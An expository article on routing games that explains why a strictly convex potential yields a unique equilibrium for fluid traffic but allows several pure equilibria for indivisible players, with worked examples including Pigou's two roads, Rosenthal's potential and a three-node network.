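# Why a convex potential gives one equilibrium in non-atomic routing but can leave several in atomic routing

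## Routing games, equilibrium and convexity

A routing game is a model of traffic in which many players each choose a way through a network whose links slow down as they fill. The players can be drivers on roads, packets of data on the Internet, or computing jobs that could run on one of several machines. Transport engineers and game theorists use these models to predict how traffic settles when nobody directs it. An equilibrium is a settled state in which no player can do better by changing route while the others keep theirs. A planner can treat the equilibrium as a forecast if there is only one, but if there are several, the model does not determine which of them the traffic will reach.

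*Load Balancing Congestion Games and their Asymptotic Behavior* (Altman and Touati, 2015) compares two versions of a routing game on a network with three nodes and three links. In one version, the traffic is a fluid of infinitely many tiny players. In the other, it is a finite number of connections (batches of similar jobs), each of which must take a single route. Both versions have a potential, a single function that tracks what any player gains or loses by switching routes. Both potentials are strictly convex, which means roughly that they are shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. The fluid version has exactly one equilibrium, but the version with whole connections can have arbitrarily many, depending on the costs of the links.

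### Links, routes and loads

A network is a set of nodes with links between them, and a route is a chain of links from an origin to a destination. Each link has a cost, usually a travel time, that depends on the link load, which is the amount of traffic on the link. The cost of a route is the sum of the costs of its links. Roughgarden (2007), in the textbook chapter *Routing Games*, assumes that link costs are never negative, vary continuously and never fall as the load rises. In the three-node network, link costs strictly rise in proportion to the load.

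A route flow is the amount of traffic on a route. The route flows from an origin to a destination must add up to the total traffic travelling from one to the other, and the load on a link is the sum of the flows on all routes that use it.

Route flows determine link loads, but link loads do not always determine route flows, as Correa and Stier-Moses (2010) point out in *Wardrop Equilibria*. Suppose one unit of traffic goes from S to T by way of M, with a north road and a south road on each half of the trip, and each of the four roads carries half a unit. These loads are the same whether half the traffic stays on the north roads and half on the south roads, or everyone changes sides at M. The ambiguity is much greater in real networks. IMA's *Network Models of Route Choice* cites practical road models with around ten thousand nodes and links, a million pairs of origin and destination, and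 a billion routes in use. A claim that an equilibrium is unique therefore has to specify whether it concerns loads or route flows.

### Who the players are

The fluid model goes back to Wardrop's *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952), which divides a flow Q among D routes in non-negative quantities q₁, q₂, …, q_D that sum to Q. The formulas describe amounts of traffic rather than individual drivers. Wardrop's notion of equilibrium is older. Correa and Stier-Moses find it in earlier work by Kohl and Knight, and credit Beckmann and colleagues with its mathematical formulation. In game theory, the fluid model is a non-atomic game, with a continuum of players who are each too small to affect any link load.

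An atomic game has finitely many players, each of whom changes the load on the links they use. Most of what follows concerns indivisible players, who must send all their traffic along one route (the literature calls such traffic "unsplittable"). Examples are a lorry and a connection that a network cannot break up. A splitting player also controls a noticeable amount of traffic but may divide it among routes in any proportions, as an Internet provider can with its subscribers' traffic. Such a player considers the total cost of all its traffic, and so takes into account that sending more of it down a link slows the rest.

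The indivisible players here all have the same size. If their sizes differ, an equilibrium may not exist. Roughgarden gives a four-node network with two players, one with one unit of traffic and the other with two, where at least one player can always do better by switching routes.

### Equilibrium on two roads

Wardrop's criterion for the fluid was that "the journey times on all the routes actually used are equal", and shorter than a single vehicle would meet on any unused route. Modern definitions relax the last part slightly. A flow is a Wardrop equilibrium if every route in use costs no more than any alternative with the same origin and destination:

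cost of r at the present loads ≤ cost of s at the present loads, whenever route r carries traffic.

For indivisible players the corresponding notion is the Nash equilibrium, a choice for each player such that nobody gains by changing alone. For a player now on route r, and any alternative s, it requires:

cost of r at the present loads ≤ cost of s at the loads after this player has moved to s.

The two conditions differ only in the loads on the right-hand side. In an atomic game, a driver who moves to a new road slows it a little for everyone there, including themselves. The extra delay to that driver is the own-load effect, which is zero in a non-atomic game.

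Two roads connect the same two towns. Road 1 takes as many minutes as there are units of traffic on it, and road 2 always takes ten minutes. Ten units of traffic travel from one town to the other. This is a scaled-up version of Pigou's example, named after the economist Arthur Pigou.

If the traffic is a fluid, all of it ends up on road 1. If one unit used road 2, road 1 would take nine minutes and the traffic on road 2 would save time by switching. With everything on road 1, both roads take ten minutes and nobody gains by moving. Road 2 is empty yet no slower than road 1, which is why the modern definition requires only that unused routes be no faster than used ones. An equilibrium need not be efficient. Putting five units on each road would reduce the average journey to seven and a half minutes, but the drivers on road 2 would switch to road 1 because it would be faster.

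Now let the traffic be ten indivisible drivers. All ten on road 1 is still an equilibrium, since a driver who switched to road 2 would still take ten minutes. But so is nine on road 1 and one on road 2. Road 1 then takes nine minutes, but it would take ten if the driver on road 2 joined it, so that driver gains nothing by switching. Two drivers on road 2 is not an equilibrium, because either of them could get through in nine minutes by moving to road 1. Sakos (2025), in *Price of Anarchy*, works through this example with n drivers and finds the same pattern for every n.

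There are two equilibria if we count by flow, meaning the number of drivers on each road, and eleven if we count by name, because any of the ten drivers could be the one on road 2. Roughgarden notes that costs in a routing game depend on how much traffic takes each link and not on whose traffic it is, so it is simpler to work with flows than with named players. The count by flow is also the relevant one for the three-node network, where swapping two connections from the same origin does not make a new equilibrium.

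All these equilibria are pure, meaning that nobody randomises. Equilibria can also involve chance. Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2020) observe in *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* that it is an equilibrium for everyone to choose between two identical roads by tossing a fair coin. Below, equilibria of atomic games are pure unless stated otherwise.

### Convex sets, convex functions and their minima

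A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set, which is close to the plain-English definition in Davenport and Romberg's *Unconstrained convex optimization*. In symbols, if u and v belong to the set, so does tu + (1 − t)v for every t between 0 and 1. A disc is convex, but a ring is not, because a line across the hole leaves the ring. One of their examples of a convex set, all lists of non-negative numbers that add up to one, is useful for traffic because each list is a possible way to share one unit of traffic among routes.

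A function f is strictly convex if its graph lies strictly below the straight line joining any two points of the graph, except at the two ends. That is,

f(tu + (1 − t)v) < t f(u) + (1 − t) f(v)

for any two different points u and v and any t strictly between 0 and 1. The function x² is the standard case. A global minimum is a point of the set where the function is as low as it gets anywhere in the set, and a local minimum is one where it is as low as it gets nearby.

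Thomas (2018), in *Convexity*, uses x² to show that a function's minima depend on the set it is minimised over. On the whole number line, the only minimum, local or global, is at 0. Removing the numbers between −1 and 0, but keeping both ends, makes −1 a local minimum, because the only nearby points still in the set are smaller numbers, where x² is larger. It is not a global minimum, since x² is 1 there and 0 at 0. Removing the numbers between −1 and 1 instead, again keeping both ends, leaves two global minima, at −1 and 1. The function is equally convex in each case, and the extra minima come from the gap in the set. On a convex set, which has no gaps, a strictly convex function has at most one local minimum, and any such minimum is global.

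The set of whole numbers from 0 to 10 has gaps, since it contains 3 and 4 but not 3.5, which is halfway between them. No whole number has another one arbitrarily close to it, so "nearby" also needs a new meaning. In a game, the natural neighbours of a point are those that one player can reach by changing route while all the others stay put. Lecture notes from the Weizmann Institute describe the pure equilibria of an atomic routing game this way, as local minima of the potential with respect to moves by single drivers.

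A strictly convex function can have two such minima. For example, (x − ½)² has one minimum over the interval from 0 to 10, at ½, but two over the whole numbers in that interval, at 0 and 1, both with value ¼. In one variable, with steps of one unit, there can be at most two minima, and they must be neighbours with equal values. With two variables there can be more minima, and their values can differ.

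In a non-atomic game, the set of possible total flows is convex even though each driver takes one whole route, as an indivisible player does. If 30 per cent of the drivers could take the north road, and 60 per cent could, then 45 per cent could too, with every driver still on one road. Ten indivisible drivers can put three or four cars on the north road but not three and a half, so their set of possible flows is not convex.

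### The three-node network

The network of Altman and Touati has two origins, A and B, and one destination, C. Direct links run from A to C and from B to C, and a crossing link between A and B carries traffic both ways. N connections start at A and N at B, all bound for C. Each takes its direct link or goes through the other origin. For example, A and B could be two computing centres, where a job that arrives at A either runs there or crosses to B, which adds a delay, and runs at B. The costs of the direct links are then the delays of running the jobs.

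If p connections from A and q from B take the detour, the crossing link carries p + q connections. The link from A to C carries the N − p connections from A that don't detour and the q from B that do, and the link from B to C likewise carries N − q + p. The cost of the crossing link is a times its load divided by N, and the cost of each direct link is b times its load divided by N, where a and b are positive constants. Dividing by N keeps the costs on the same scale for any number of connections, so one can compare ten connections per origin with a thousand, or with a fluid.

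With the fractions x = p/N and y = q/N, the costs of the four routes are:

| Origin | Route | Connections on it | Cost of the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | direct to C | N − p | b(1 − x + y) |
| A | through B | p | a(x + y) + b(1 + x − y) |
| B | direct to C | N − q | b(1 + x − y) |
| B | through A | q | a(x + y) + b(1 − x + y) |

Take N = 10, a = 1 and b = 4, and let three connections from A and one from B take the detour. The crossing link then has a load of 4 and a cost of 0.4. The link from A to C has a load of 8 and a cost of 3.2, and the link from B to C has a load of 12 and a cost of 4.8. A connection that goes from A through B has a total cost of 0.4 + 4.8 = 5.2. If it switched to the direct link, its cost would be 3.6 rather than 3.2, because it would raise the load on that link to 9. Switching would still lower its cost, so this is not an equilibrium.

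In the fluid version, x and y can be any numbers from 0 to 1, so the possible flows fill a square, which is a convex set. With indivisible connections, p and q are whole numbers from 0 to N, and the possible flows are a grid of (N + 1)² separate points inside that square, or 121 points when N is 10. The link loads in this network determine the route flows, because the load on the crossing link gives p + q and the load on the link from A to C gives q − p. Any two different equilibria here therefore put different amounts of traffic on the links.

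## Writing down the potential of a routing game

A driver who changes roads alters the journey times of many other people, so it is surprising that one function can track every driver's incentives. Monderer and Shapley gave such functions a general definition in 1996. A function P of all the players' choices is a potential if, whenever one player switches and everyone else stays put,

change in P = change in that player's own cost.

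Delays to the other players do not appear in this equation. The pure equilibria are therefore the points where no player can lower P by moving alone. Adding a constant to P does not affect how much a move changes it, so we can drop any term that does not depend on the players' choices.

In non-atomic routing, a single player is too small to change the potential, so the definition uses small amounts of traffic instead. If an amount ε moves from route r to route s, the potential should change by ε times (the cost of s minus the cost of r), with an error that becomes negligible relative to ε as ε shrinks.

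### An area for a fluid, a sum for whole players

Both kinds of potential have one term for each link. For a fluid, draw the cost of the link as a curve against its load. The link's term is the area under the curve from zero to the actual load. If link e has cost function cₑ and load fₑ, the potential is the sum over all links of

∫ cₑ(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = fₑ.

When a small amount ε of traffic moves from route r to route s, the load on each link that belongs only to s rises by ε. The area under that link's cost curve grows by a strip of width ε whose height is the link's present cost. Each link that belongs only to r loses a similar strip, and links on both routes keep their loads. The total area therefore changes by ε × (cost of s − cost of r), as the definition requires.

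Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955), in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, turned Wardrop's criterion into a minimisation problem of this form. Nagurney (2003), in *Influence of Beckmann, McGuire, and Winsten's Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, credits them with the first rigorous mathematical formulation of the criterion. At a minimum of the potential, no shift of traffic can lower it, so the flow is a Wardrop equilibrium. Their result replaces many separate decisions with one optimisation problem, but showing that the problem has only one solution takes a further argument.

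For indivisible players of equal size, a sum takes the place of the area. If n players use a link, its term is

c(1) + c(2) + … + c(n),

the cost of the link with one player on it, plus the cost with two, and so on up to the actual load. Rosenthal (1973), in *The Network Equilibrium Problem in Integers*, set this sum beside the integral and proved that it works for whole players.

Suppose a player switches from route S to route T. On a link that belongs only to T, the load rises from n to n + 1, and the link's sum gains the term c(n + 1), which is the player's new cost there. On a link that belongs only to S, the load falls from n to n − 1, and the sum loses the term c(n), which was the player's cost there. The loads on all other links stay the same. The potential therefore changes by the cost of T after the move minus the cost of S before it, which is the change in the player's own cost.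 Rosenthal points out that the proof does not require costs to be positive or to rise with the load.

Rosenthal's sum is also the area under a staircase whose step between n − 1 and n has height c(n). If the cost rises with the load, the staircase lies above the smooth cost curve because of the own-load effect. For a link whose cost is k times its load, the area under the curve is kn²/2 and the area under the staircase is kn(n + 1)/2, a difference of kn/2.

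### Minima and equilibria

A finite number of players with a finite number of routes have only finitely many combinations of choices, so Rosenthal's sum has a smallest value. At that value, no player can lower the sum by switching routes. Rosenthal concluded that every solution of the integer minimisation problem is a pure equilibrium, and therefore that at least one always exists.

An equilibrium need not minimise the potential, so a search for the lowest value can miss some equilibria. Rosenthal gives an example with two travellers, one going from A to B and the other from A to C. Both must first take either an upper or a lower road out of A, and each road costs a traveller 1 if used alone and at least 2 if shared. The second leg costs nothing, except that going from the lower road to C costs 1. If the traveller to B takes the lower road and the traveller to C the upper one, each has a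 cost of 1 and the potential is 2. If they swap roads, the cost for the traveller to C rises to 2 and the potential to 3. This is still an equilibrium, because a traveller who changed roads would have to share, at a cost of at least 2, and neither has a cost above 2 now.

Solving the fluid problem and rounding the answer is also unreliable. In another of Rosenthal's examples, six travellers start from the same place, each bound for a different destination. Each has a private direct road, which costs 40 times the square of its load, and can also use a shared road, which costs 7 plus its load. If the travellers were divisible, each would send half of their traffic by each route. The shared road would carry 3 units, and both routes would cost 10. Indivisible travellers all take the shared road, which then costs 13, because going direct would cost 40. This is the only equilibrium, and it puts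 6 units on the shared road, twice as many as the fluid solution.

If the fluid solution happens to assign every traveller to a single route, it is also an equilibrium for indivisible players. Each route in use then has no more delay than its alternatives at the current loads, and a traveller who switches to an alternative can only increase the delay on it.

### The two potentials of the three-node network

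In the fluid version of Altman and Touati's network, with fractions x and y of the traffic from A and B on the detour, the crossing link costs a(x + y), and its area is (a/2)(x + y)². The direct links have loads 1 − (x − y) and 1 + (x − y), each with a cost of b times its load. Together their areas are

(b/2)[(1 − (x − y))² + (1 + (x − y))²] = b + b(x − y)².

Without the constant b, the potential is

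F(x, y) = (a/2)(x + y)² + b(x − y)².

Altman and Touati arrive at the same formula, although an intermediate line of their derivation has b/2 where it should have b.

For N whole connections at each origin, p from A and q from B take the detour, and the sums replace the areas. The crossing link costs a/N with one connection on it, 2a/N with two, and so on up to p + q connections. Since 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2, its term is (a/2N)(p + q)(p + q + 1). Write d for p − q. The direct links carry N − d and N + d connections, so together they contribute

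(b/2N)[(N − d)(N − d + 1) + (N + d)(N + d + 1)] = b(N + 1) + (b/N)d².

The terms in d itself cancel because one direct link gains what the other loses. Dropping the constant b(N + 1) gives

Φ(p, q) = (a/2N)(p + q)(p + q + 1) + (b/N)(p − q)².

The earlier numerical example, with N = 10, a = 1 and b = 4, provides a check. With three connections from A and one from B on the detour, Φ is 1 + 1.6 = 2.6. If one connection from A switches to its direct link, Φ falls to 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The drop of 1.6 equals the fall in that connection's cost, from 5.2 to 3.6.

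To compare the formulas, put p = Nx and q = Ny. Then

Φ = N·F(x, y) + (a/2)(x + y).

Apart from the factor N, the only difference is the term (a/2)(x + y), which comes from the own-load effect on the crossing link. This term is linear in x and y, so it adds no curvature.

F is strictly convex. Take two different points of the square, and let σ be the difference between their values of x + y and δ the difference between their values of x − y. At a fraction t of the way from one point to the other, the straight line joining the two points of the graph lies above F by exactly

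t(1 − t)[(a/2)σ² + bδ²].

Two different points cannot have both the same sum and the same difference, so at least one of σ and δ is not zero, and the gap is positive. For Φ, the gap between the same two points is N times as large, so Φ is also strictly convex if p and q can take any values, not only whole numbers. Strict convexity therefore cannot explain why the fluid has one equilibrium while the whole connections can have several.

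### Potential and total travel cost

The potential differs from the total time that everyone spends travelling, though the two are easy to confuse in the fluid version of the three-node network. Each link's cost there is proportional to its load, so the area under its cost line is half the load times the cost. Total travel cost is therefore exactly twice the potential (with the constant b put back), and both are lowest at the same flow.

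They differ in the earlier two-road example, where road 1's time in minutes equals its load and road 2 always takes ten minutes. With z of the ten units on road 1, the fluid potential is z²/2 + 10(10 − z), Rosenthal's sum is z(z + 1)/2 + 10(10 − z), and total travel time is z² + 10(10 − z).

| Traffic on road 1 | Fluid potential | Rosenthal's sum | Total travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.5 | 65 | 75 |
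| 8 | 52 | 56 | 84 |
| 9 | 50.5 | 55 | 91 |
| 10 | 50 | 55 | 100 |

The fluid potential is lowest with all the traffic on road 1, which is the Wardrop equilibrium. Rosenthal's sum is lowest with nine or ten drivers on road 1, which are the two equilibria of the atomic game. Total travel time is lowest with five drivers on road 1. If a sixth driver joins them, that driver's journey shortens from ten minutes to six, and Rosenthal's sum falls by 4. But the five drivers already on the road each lose a minute, so total travel time rises by one minute.

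### Games without a potential

Beckmann's integral requires each link's cost to depend only on that link's own load. In practice, traffic on one road can also slow traffic on another, for instance where cars turn across an oncoming lane. Nagurney recounts how Stella Dafermos extended the method in the early 1970s to symmetric interactions, where extra traffic on one road affects a second road's cost just as extra traffic on the second affects the first road's cost. Without symmetry, the equilibrium conditions no longer come from a minimisation problem, and researchers turned to the more general variational inequality.

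For whole players, Rosenthal's proof depends on each switch moving one unit and on the player caring only about that unit. In Rosenthal's own counterexample, player 1 sends one vehicle from A to B, while player 2, a dispatcher, sends two from A to C and wants to minimise their combined cost. Every vehicle sets out on either a left or a right road. The costs to player 1 and player 2, in that order, are:

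| Player 1 | Player 2: both left | Player 2: one each way | Player 2: both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 9, 34 | 7, 11 | 5, 12 |
| right | 0, 30 | 6, 15 | 7, 14 |

Start with player 1 on the left and player 2's vehicles split, one on the left and one on the right. Player 1 gains 1 by moving right. Player 2 then gains 1 by sending both vehicles right, player 1 gains 2 by going back to the left, and player 2 gains 1 by returning one vehicle to the left, which brings them back to where they began. A potential would have to fall by 5 over these moves and still end at its original value, so this game has no potential. It has no pure equilibrium either, because in each of the six cells at least one player gains by moving.

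Monderer and Shapley proved that a finite game has a potential exactly when the movers' changes in cost add up to zero around every closed loop of four single-player moves, like this one. *Characterizing the Existence of Potential Functions in Weighted Congestion Games* (Harks, Klimm and Möhring, 2011) applies this test to players of unequal size, where each player's cost is their size times the cost per unit of traffic.

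A simple case is a car of size 1 and a lorry of size 2 that can share a road with cost function c, while each also has a free private road. Let the car join the shared road, then the lorry, and then let the car leave, followed by the lorry. The car pays c(1) on joining and saves c(3) on leaving. The lorry pays 2c(3) and later saves 2c(2). Around the loop, the changes add up to

c(1) + c(3) − 2c(2),

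which is zero only if the cost rises as much from load 1 to load 2 as it does from 2 to 3. If the cost equals the load, the total is 1 + 3 − 4 = 0. If it is the square of the load, the total is 1 + 9 − 8 = 2, and the game has no potential. It still has an equilibrium, with both vehicles on their private roads, so the absence of a potential removes a guarantee without ruling out an equilibrium.

Harks and colleagues repeated the argument for all sizes and all amounts of other traffic. They found that if every game with costs from a given family has a potential, then all the costs in that family must be affine, meaning a constant plus a multiple of the load. A particular game can still have a potential without affine costs. For players of sizes 1, 2 and 5, they constructed a cost that rises, falls and rises again as the load grows, and every game with those players and that cost has a potential.

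With affine costs, the potential is easy to write down. A link with cost αL + β at load L contributes

(α/2)(L² + the sum of the squared sizes of the players on it) + βL.

If a player of size w joins a link that already carries L, this term grows by w(α(L + w) + β), the player's size times the new cost per unit. When all sizes are 1, the term is Rosenthal's sum. Panagopoulou and Spirakis, in *Algorithms for Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, give an equivalent formula, twice as large, and attribute it to Fotakis and co-authors.

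Fotakis, Kontogiannis and Spirakis (2005), in *Selfish unsplittable flows*, report that unequal sizes destroy exact potentials even in very simple games. This is compatible with the result of Harks and colleagues because the two groups define a player's cost differently. If the lorry's cost is its travel time, not multiplied by its size, the changes around the car and lorry loop add up to c(1) − c(2) = −1 even for a cost equal to the load, whereas an exact potential requires them to add up to zero. Multiplying a player's costs by a fixed positive number never changes which route is best, so both versions have the same equilibria. Fotakis and colleagues accordingly prove that a pure equilibrium always exists when costs are linear, and give examples with other costs where there is none.

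A weighted potential relaxes the definition by letting the change in each player's cost be a fixed positive multiple of the change in the potential, where the multiple can differ between players. It still guarantees a pure equilibrium. Harks and colleagues showed that this adds only one family of costs that works for all player sizes, the exponentials a·exp(φL) + b with the same φ on every link. Harks and Klimm later proved, for smooth costs, that any family outside these two allows games with no pure equilibrium. For quadratic costs, *Approximate pure nash equilibria in weighted congestion games* uses approximate potentials to show something weaker, that there is always a choice of routes from which no player can cut their cost by more than a factor of 4/3.

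## Proving that the continuous game has one equilibrium

A strictly convex function has at most one minimum on a convex set, but that alone does not show that a game has one equilibrium. Rosenthal's game with two travellers has an equilibrium that does not minimise the potential. For the continuous game, we therefore also have to show that every equilibrium minimises the potential.

### The proof in five steps

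Let P be the fluid potential, and assume that link costs are continuous and never fall as the load rises. P is the sum of the areas under the link cost curves. Each area grows with load at a rate equal to the link cost, which never falls, so P is convex. The last step of the proof also assumes that P is strictly convex in the route flows, as F is in the three-node network.

1. The possible flows form a closed, bounded, convex set. Route flows cannot be negative, and the flows between each origin and destination must add up to the traffic that travels between them. Any weighted average of two flows that meet these conditions meets them too. A continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches its lowest value somewhere, so P has a minimum. A minimum is a Wardrop equilibrium, so the game has at least one.

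2. At a Wardrop equilibrium h, no tiny shift of traffic between two routes lowers P to first order. Moving an amount ε from route r to route s changes P by ε × (cost of s − cost of r), apart from an error that becomes negligible relative to ε. Only a route in use has traffic to lose, and at an equilibrium such a route costs no more than any alternative. The first-order change is therefore zero or positive.

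3. Every feasible change of flow is a sum of such shifts, and their first-order effects add up. Let g be any other possible flow. Between each origin and destination, some routes carry more traffic in h than in g and others carry less, and the total excess equals the total shortfall. We can therefore turn h into g by moving traffic from routes with an excess to routes with a shortfall. To go only a small fraction t of the way, we move t times each of those amounts. None of the shifts lowers P to first order, so neither does their sum. This is the step that needs infinitesimal moves.

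4. For a convex function, this makes h a global minimum. By convexity, the value of P a fraction t of the way from h to g is at most (1 − t)P(h) + tP(g). Subtract P(h) and divide by t, and the average rate of change over that stretch is at most P(g) − P(h). As t shrinks, the average rate approaches the first-order rate, which is zero or positive. So P(g) is at least P(h), whatever g is.

5. Two minima of a strictly convex function would have a better point between them. If h and g were different minima, the flow halfway between them would also be possible, because the set is convex, and P would be lower there than at either. So P has only one minimum, and since every equilibrium is a minimum, the game has only one equilibrium.

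To illustrate the third step, suppose three parallel routes carry 5, 3 and 2 units at an equilibrium, and 2, 4 and 4 units in some other flow. We reach the second flow by moving one unit from the first route to the second and two units from the first route to the third. To go a thousandth of the way, we move 0.001 and 0.002 units. The effects of these shifts add up because, to first order, the area for each link changes by its present cost times the change in its load, and the change in load is the sum of the changes from the separate shifts. Shifts this small do not noticeably alter the costs that apply to the other shifts. Indivisible players move in larger amounts, so the argument fails for them here.

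The condition reached at the end of the third step fits into one line. For every possible flow g,

the sum over all routes r of (cost of r at h) × (g_r − h_r) ≥ 0.

If we froze every cost at its equilibrium level, no other assignment of the traffic would have a lower total cost. This is a variational inequality, a kind of condition researchers turned to for games without a potential. Rockafellar (1994) explains in *Monotone Relations and Network Equilibrium* that when the costs are the slopes of a function, the inequality is necessary for a minimum of that function, and sufficient if the function is convex. He adds that the inequality makes good sense in this form only if the set of possible flows is convex.

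*Potential in Population Games* (Milchtaich, 2024) proves the corresponding result for a much wider class of games with large populations. The players there maximise payoffs, so the signs are reversed. Every local maximum of the potential is an equilibrium, and if the potential is concave, every equilibrium is a global maximum. A strictly concave potential therefore allows at most one equilibrium. The paper defines a potential using only its changes along straight lines inside the set of possible strategies, and the five steps use the same changes.

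All drivers on a link must also have the same cost. If some drivers mind congestion more than others, there may be no shared potential to minimise.

### What is unique: loads, route flows or costs

P depends on the route flows only through the link loads. If the cost of every link strictly increases with its load, then P is strictly convex in the loads. The possible loads also form a convex set, so the last step of the proof applies to them, and all equilibria have the same link loads. Their route flows may differ, because P may not be strictly convex in the route flows.

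In the earlier trip from S to T by way of M, many route flows put half a unit on each of the four roads. If each road costs as much as its load, these are the equilibrium loads, and three of the flows that produce them are:

| Roads taken | Everyone changes sides at M | Even mix | Nobody changes sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| north, then north | 0 | ¼ | ½ |
| north, then south | ½ | ¼ | 0 |
| south, then north | ½ | ¼ | 0 |
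| south, then south | 0 | ¼ | ½ |

In every column each route costs ½ + ½ = 1, so all three flows are Wardrop equilibria. The potential is also ½ in every column, so it is not strictly convex. A strictly convex function would be lower at the even mix, which lies halfway between the other two flows. Every other flow on the line between the two outer flows is also an equilibrium.

*Balancing Traffic in Networks* (Mertikopoulos and Moustakas, 2009) measures this freedom by a network's redundancy, the number of independent ways to rearrange route flows without changing any link load. In the example, four route flows that add up to one can vary in three independent ways. The loads can vary in only two, one for each half of the trip, so the redundancy is 1. With strictly increasing costs, the equilibrium route flows form a convex set whose dimension is at most the redundancy, and equals it if some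 equilibrium uses every route. If the redundancy is zero, the route flows are unique.

Large networks rarely have zero redundancy. If every pair of origin and destination has at least two routes, the redundancy is at least the number of pairs minus the number of links. A road model of about the size that IMA describes, with a million pairs and ten thousand links, therefore has a redundancy of at least 990,000.

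With strictly increasing costs, the equilibrium loads are unique on any network, but whether the route flows are also unique depends on the network. Mertikopoulos and Moustakas note that much of the literature overlooked this, citing Sandholm (2001) and Fischer and Vöcking (2004), who presumed that strictly increasing costs make the whole equilibrium unique. Altman and Touati similarly write in their introduction that non-atomic games have a unique equilibrium on any network. Fischer and Vöcking had also suggested that if drivers gradually imitate others on faster routes, traffic converges to a single flow, but their argument covered only the case of a unique equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and Moustakas prove that traffic converges this way from almost every starting point even when there are many equilibria.

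Planners who only want to know how busy each road will be can ignore the ambiguity. For example, *Single-level reformulations for network pricing under Wardrop equilibrium with separable affine costs* (2026) models traffic that responds to tolls. A toll adds a fixed amount to the cost of using a road, so strictly increasing costs stay strictly increasing, and each set of tolls leads to one set of loads.

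Other questions depend on route flows, such as where the vehicles on a particular bridge come from. Bar-Gera and Luzon, in *Non-unique route flow solutions for user-equilibrium assignments*, observe that such uses of route flows have become more important in practice, and use a model of Israel's road network to examine how much the ambiguity can affect an analysis. A common remedy is to add a rule that selects one equilibrium. Borchers, Breeuwsma and colleagues (2015) study proportionality rules and give conditions of this kind that determine the route flows completely. In the example, we could require travellers at M to divide between north and south in the same proportion whichever road they arrived by, which selects the even mix. The rule is an extra assumption about behaviour, since travellers have no reason of their own to prefer one column of the table to another.

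If link costs never fall as traffic grows but can stay level, even the link loads may not be unique at equilibrium. Suppose two parallel roads each take ten minutes with up to six units of traffic, and one minute more for every unit beyond six. If ten units of traffic use the roads, any split with four to six units on each is an equilibrium, because both roads take ten minutes. With seven units on one road, that road would take eleven minutes and some drivers would switch to the other.

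Both roads take ten minutes at all of these equilibria. In general, each link has the same cost at every equilibrium. To see why, draw a straight line between two equilibria. Both minimize P, and P is convex, so P is constant along the line. Each link's area is also convex along the line, so it never rises above the values interpolated linearly between its two ends. If one link's area fell below those values, no other link could make up the difference, and the sum of the areas, P, would fall too. Each area therefore changes at a constant rate along the line, and that rate is the link's cost times the fixed difference in its load between the two equilibria. If the load differs, the cost must be constant along the line, and so the same at both equilibria.

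Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini (2023), in *Monotonicity of Equilibria in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, reach the same conclusion through a dual problem, an equivalent optimisation problem whose unknowns are link costs instead of loads. The dual is strictly convex even when P is only convex, so only one set of link costs solves it. According to *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019), Fukushima proved this in 1984 for road networks. If a link's cost strictly rises with its load, only one load can produce the equilibrium cost, which gives a second proof that the loads are unique.

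Journey times can therefore be forecast under weak assumptions, since each traveller's journey time is the same in every equilibrium. Forecasting the traffic on each road requires travel times that strictly rise with traffic, and forecasting who drives where requires either a network without redundancy or an additional rule.

### The proof on the three-node network

In the three-node network, the fractions x and y of the traffic from A and B that take the detour fill a square, and the potential is

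F(x, y) = (a/2)(x + y)² + b(x − y)².

Altman and Touati prove uniqueness from the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how F curves:

| | with respect to x | with respect to y |
|---|---|---|
| with respect to x | a + 2b | a − 2b |
| with respect to y | a − 2b | a + 2b |

This matrix multiplies vectors along the diagonal, where x and y rise together, by (a + 2b) + (a − 2b) = 2a. It multiplies vectors perpendicular to the diagonal, where x rises as y falls, by (a + 2b) − (a − 2b) = 4b. These are its eigenvalues, and the curvature of F in any other direction lies between them. Both are positive, which confirms that F is strictly convex. With a = 1 and b = 4, the eigenvalues are 2 and 16, so F curves eight times as much across the diagonal as along it.

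F is a sum of squares, so it is never negative, and F(0, 0) = 0. Its only minimum, and so the only equilibrium, is x = y = 0, where nobody takes the detour. The network has zero redundancy, so the route flows are also unique.

We can also check the result without the matrix, by looking at the incentives directly. For traffic from A, the detour costs more than the direct link by

a(x + y) + 2b(x − y),

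and for traffic from B it costs more by

a(x + y) − 2b(x − y).

These are also the slopes of F with respect to x and y. If traffic from A uses the detour at an equilibrium, the first expression cannot be positive, and if traffic from B does, the second cannot be. If both groups use the detour, the sum of the two expressions, 2a(x + y), cannot be positive either, which is impossible because x + y is greater than zero. If only traffic from A uses it, then y = 0 and the first expression is (a + 2b)x, which is positive, so this is also impossible. The same argument applies to B. Adding the two conditions is the third step of the proof applied to this example. Traffic from A that returns to its direct link adds load there and removes load from the link from B to C, while traffic from B does the reverse. When both groups return together, these effects cancel, and only the saving on the crossing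 link remains.

The point x = 0.3, y = 0.1, with a = 1 and b = 4, shows why we have to consider all the shifts together. Traffic from A would save 2 by leaving the detour, but traffic from B would lose 1.2, because the direct link from B to C is the busier of the two. Moving both groups a small fraction t of the way towards (0, 0) takes 0.3t of A's traffic and 0.1t of B's off the detour. The first shift lowers F by 0.6t and the second raises it by 0.12t, so F falls by 0.48t. A move towards the minimum can therefore include shifts that nobody would want to make. But if the total change in F is negative, at least one shift must lower F, so the point cannot be an equilibrium.

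At x = y = 0, all four routes have delay b, so the detour is as fast as the direct link. Mertikopoulos and Moustakas show that if, at some equilibrium, each pair sends all its traffic along one route that is strictly faster than its alternatives, then that equilibrium is the only one, even in a network with redundancy. Their result does not apply here because the routes tie, so uniqueness depends on the curvature of F.

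### Potentials with a kink

The third step also requires the potential to be smooth, meaning that it has no kinks. Otherwise, first-order effects don't add up. A strictly convex function on a convex set can still have a kink, and then the proof fails even though players can move by arbitrarily small amounts.

Two people share a taxi that leaves when the later of them arrives. If they arrive x and y hours late, with x and y anywhere between 0 and 1, each loses max(x, y) hours. Since both lose the same amount, this loss is itself a potential. It is convex, and its only minimum is at x = y = 0. But every point with x = y is an equilibrium. If both arrive half an hour late, neither can make the taxi leave sooner by arriving earlier, and either would delay it by arriving later. The equilibria are exactly the points where the graph of max(x, y) has a kink.

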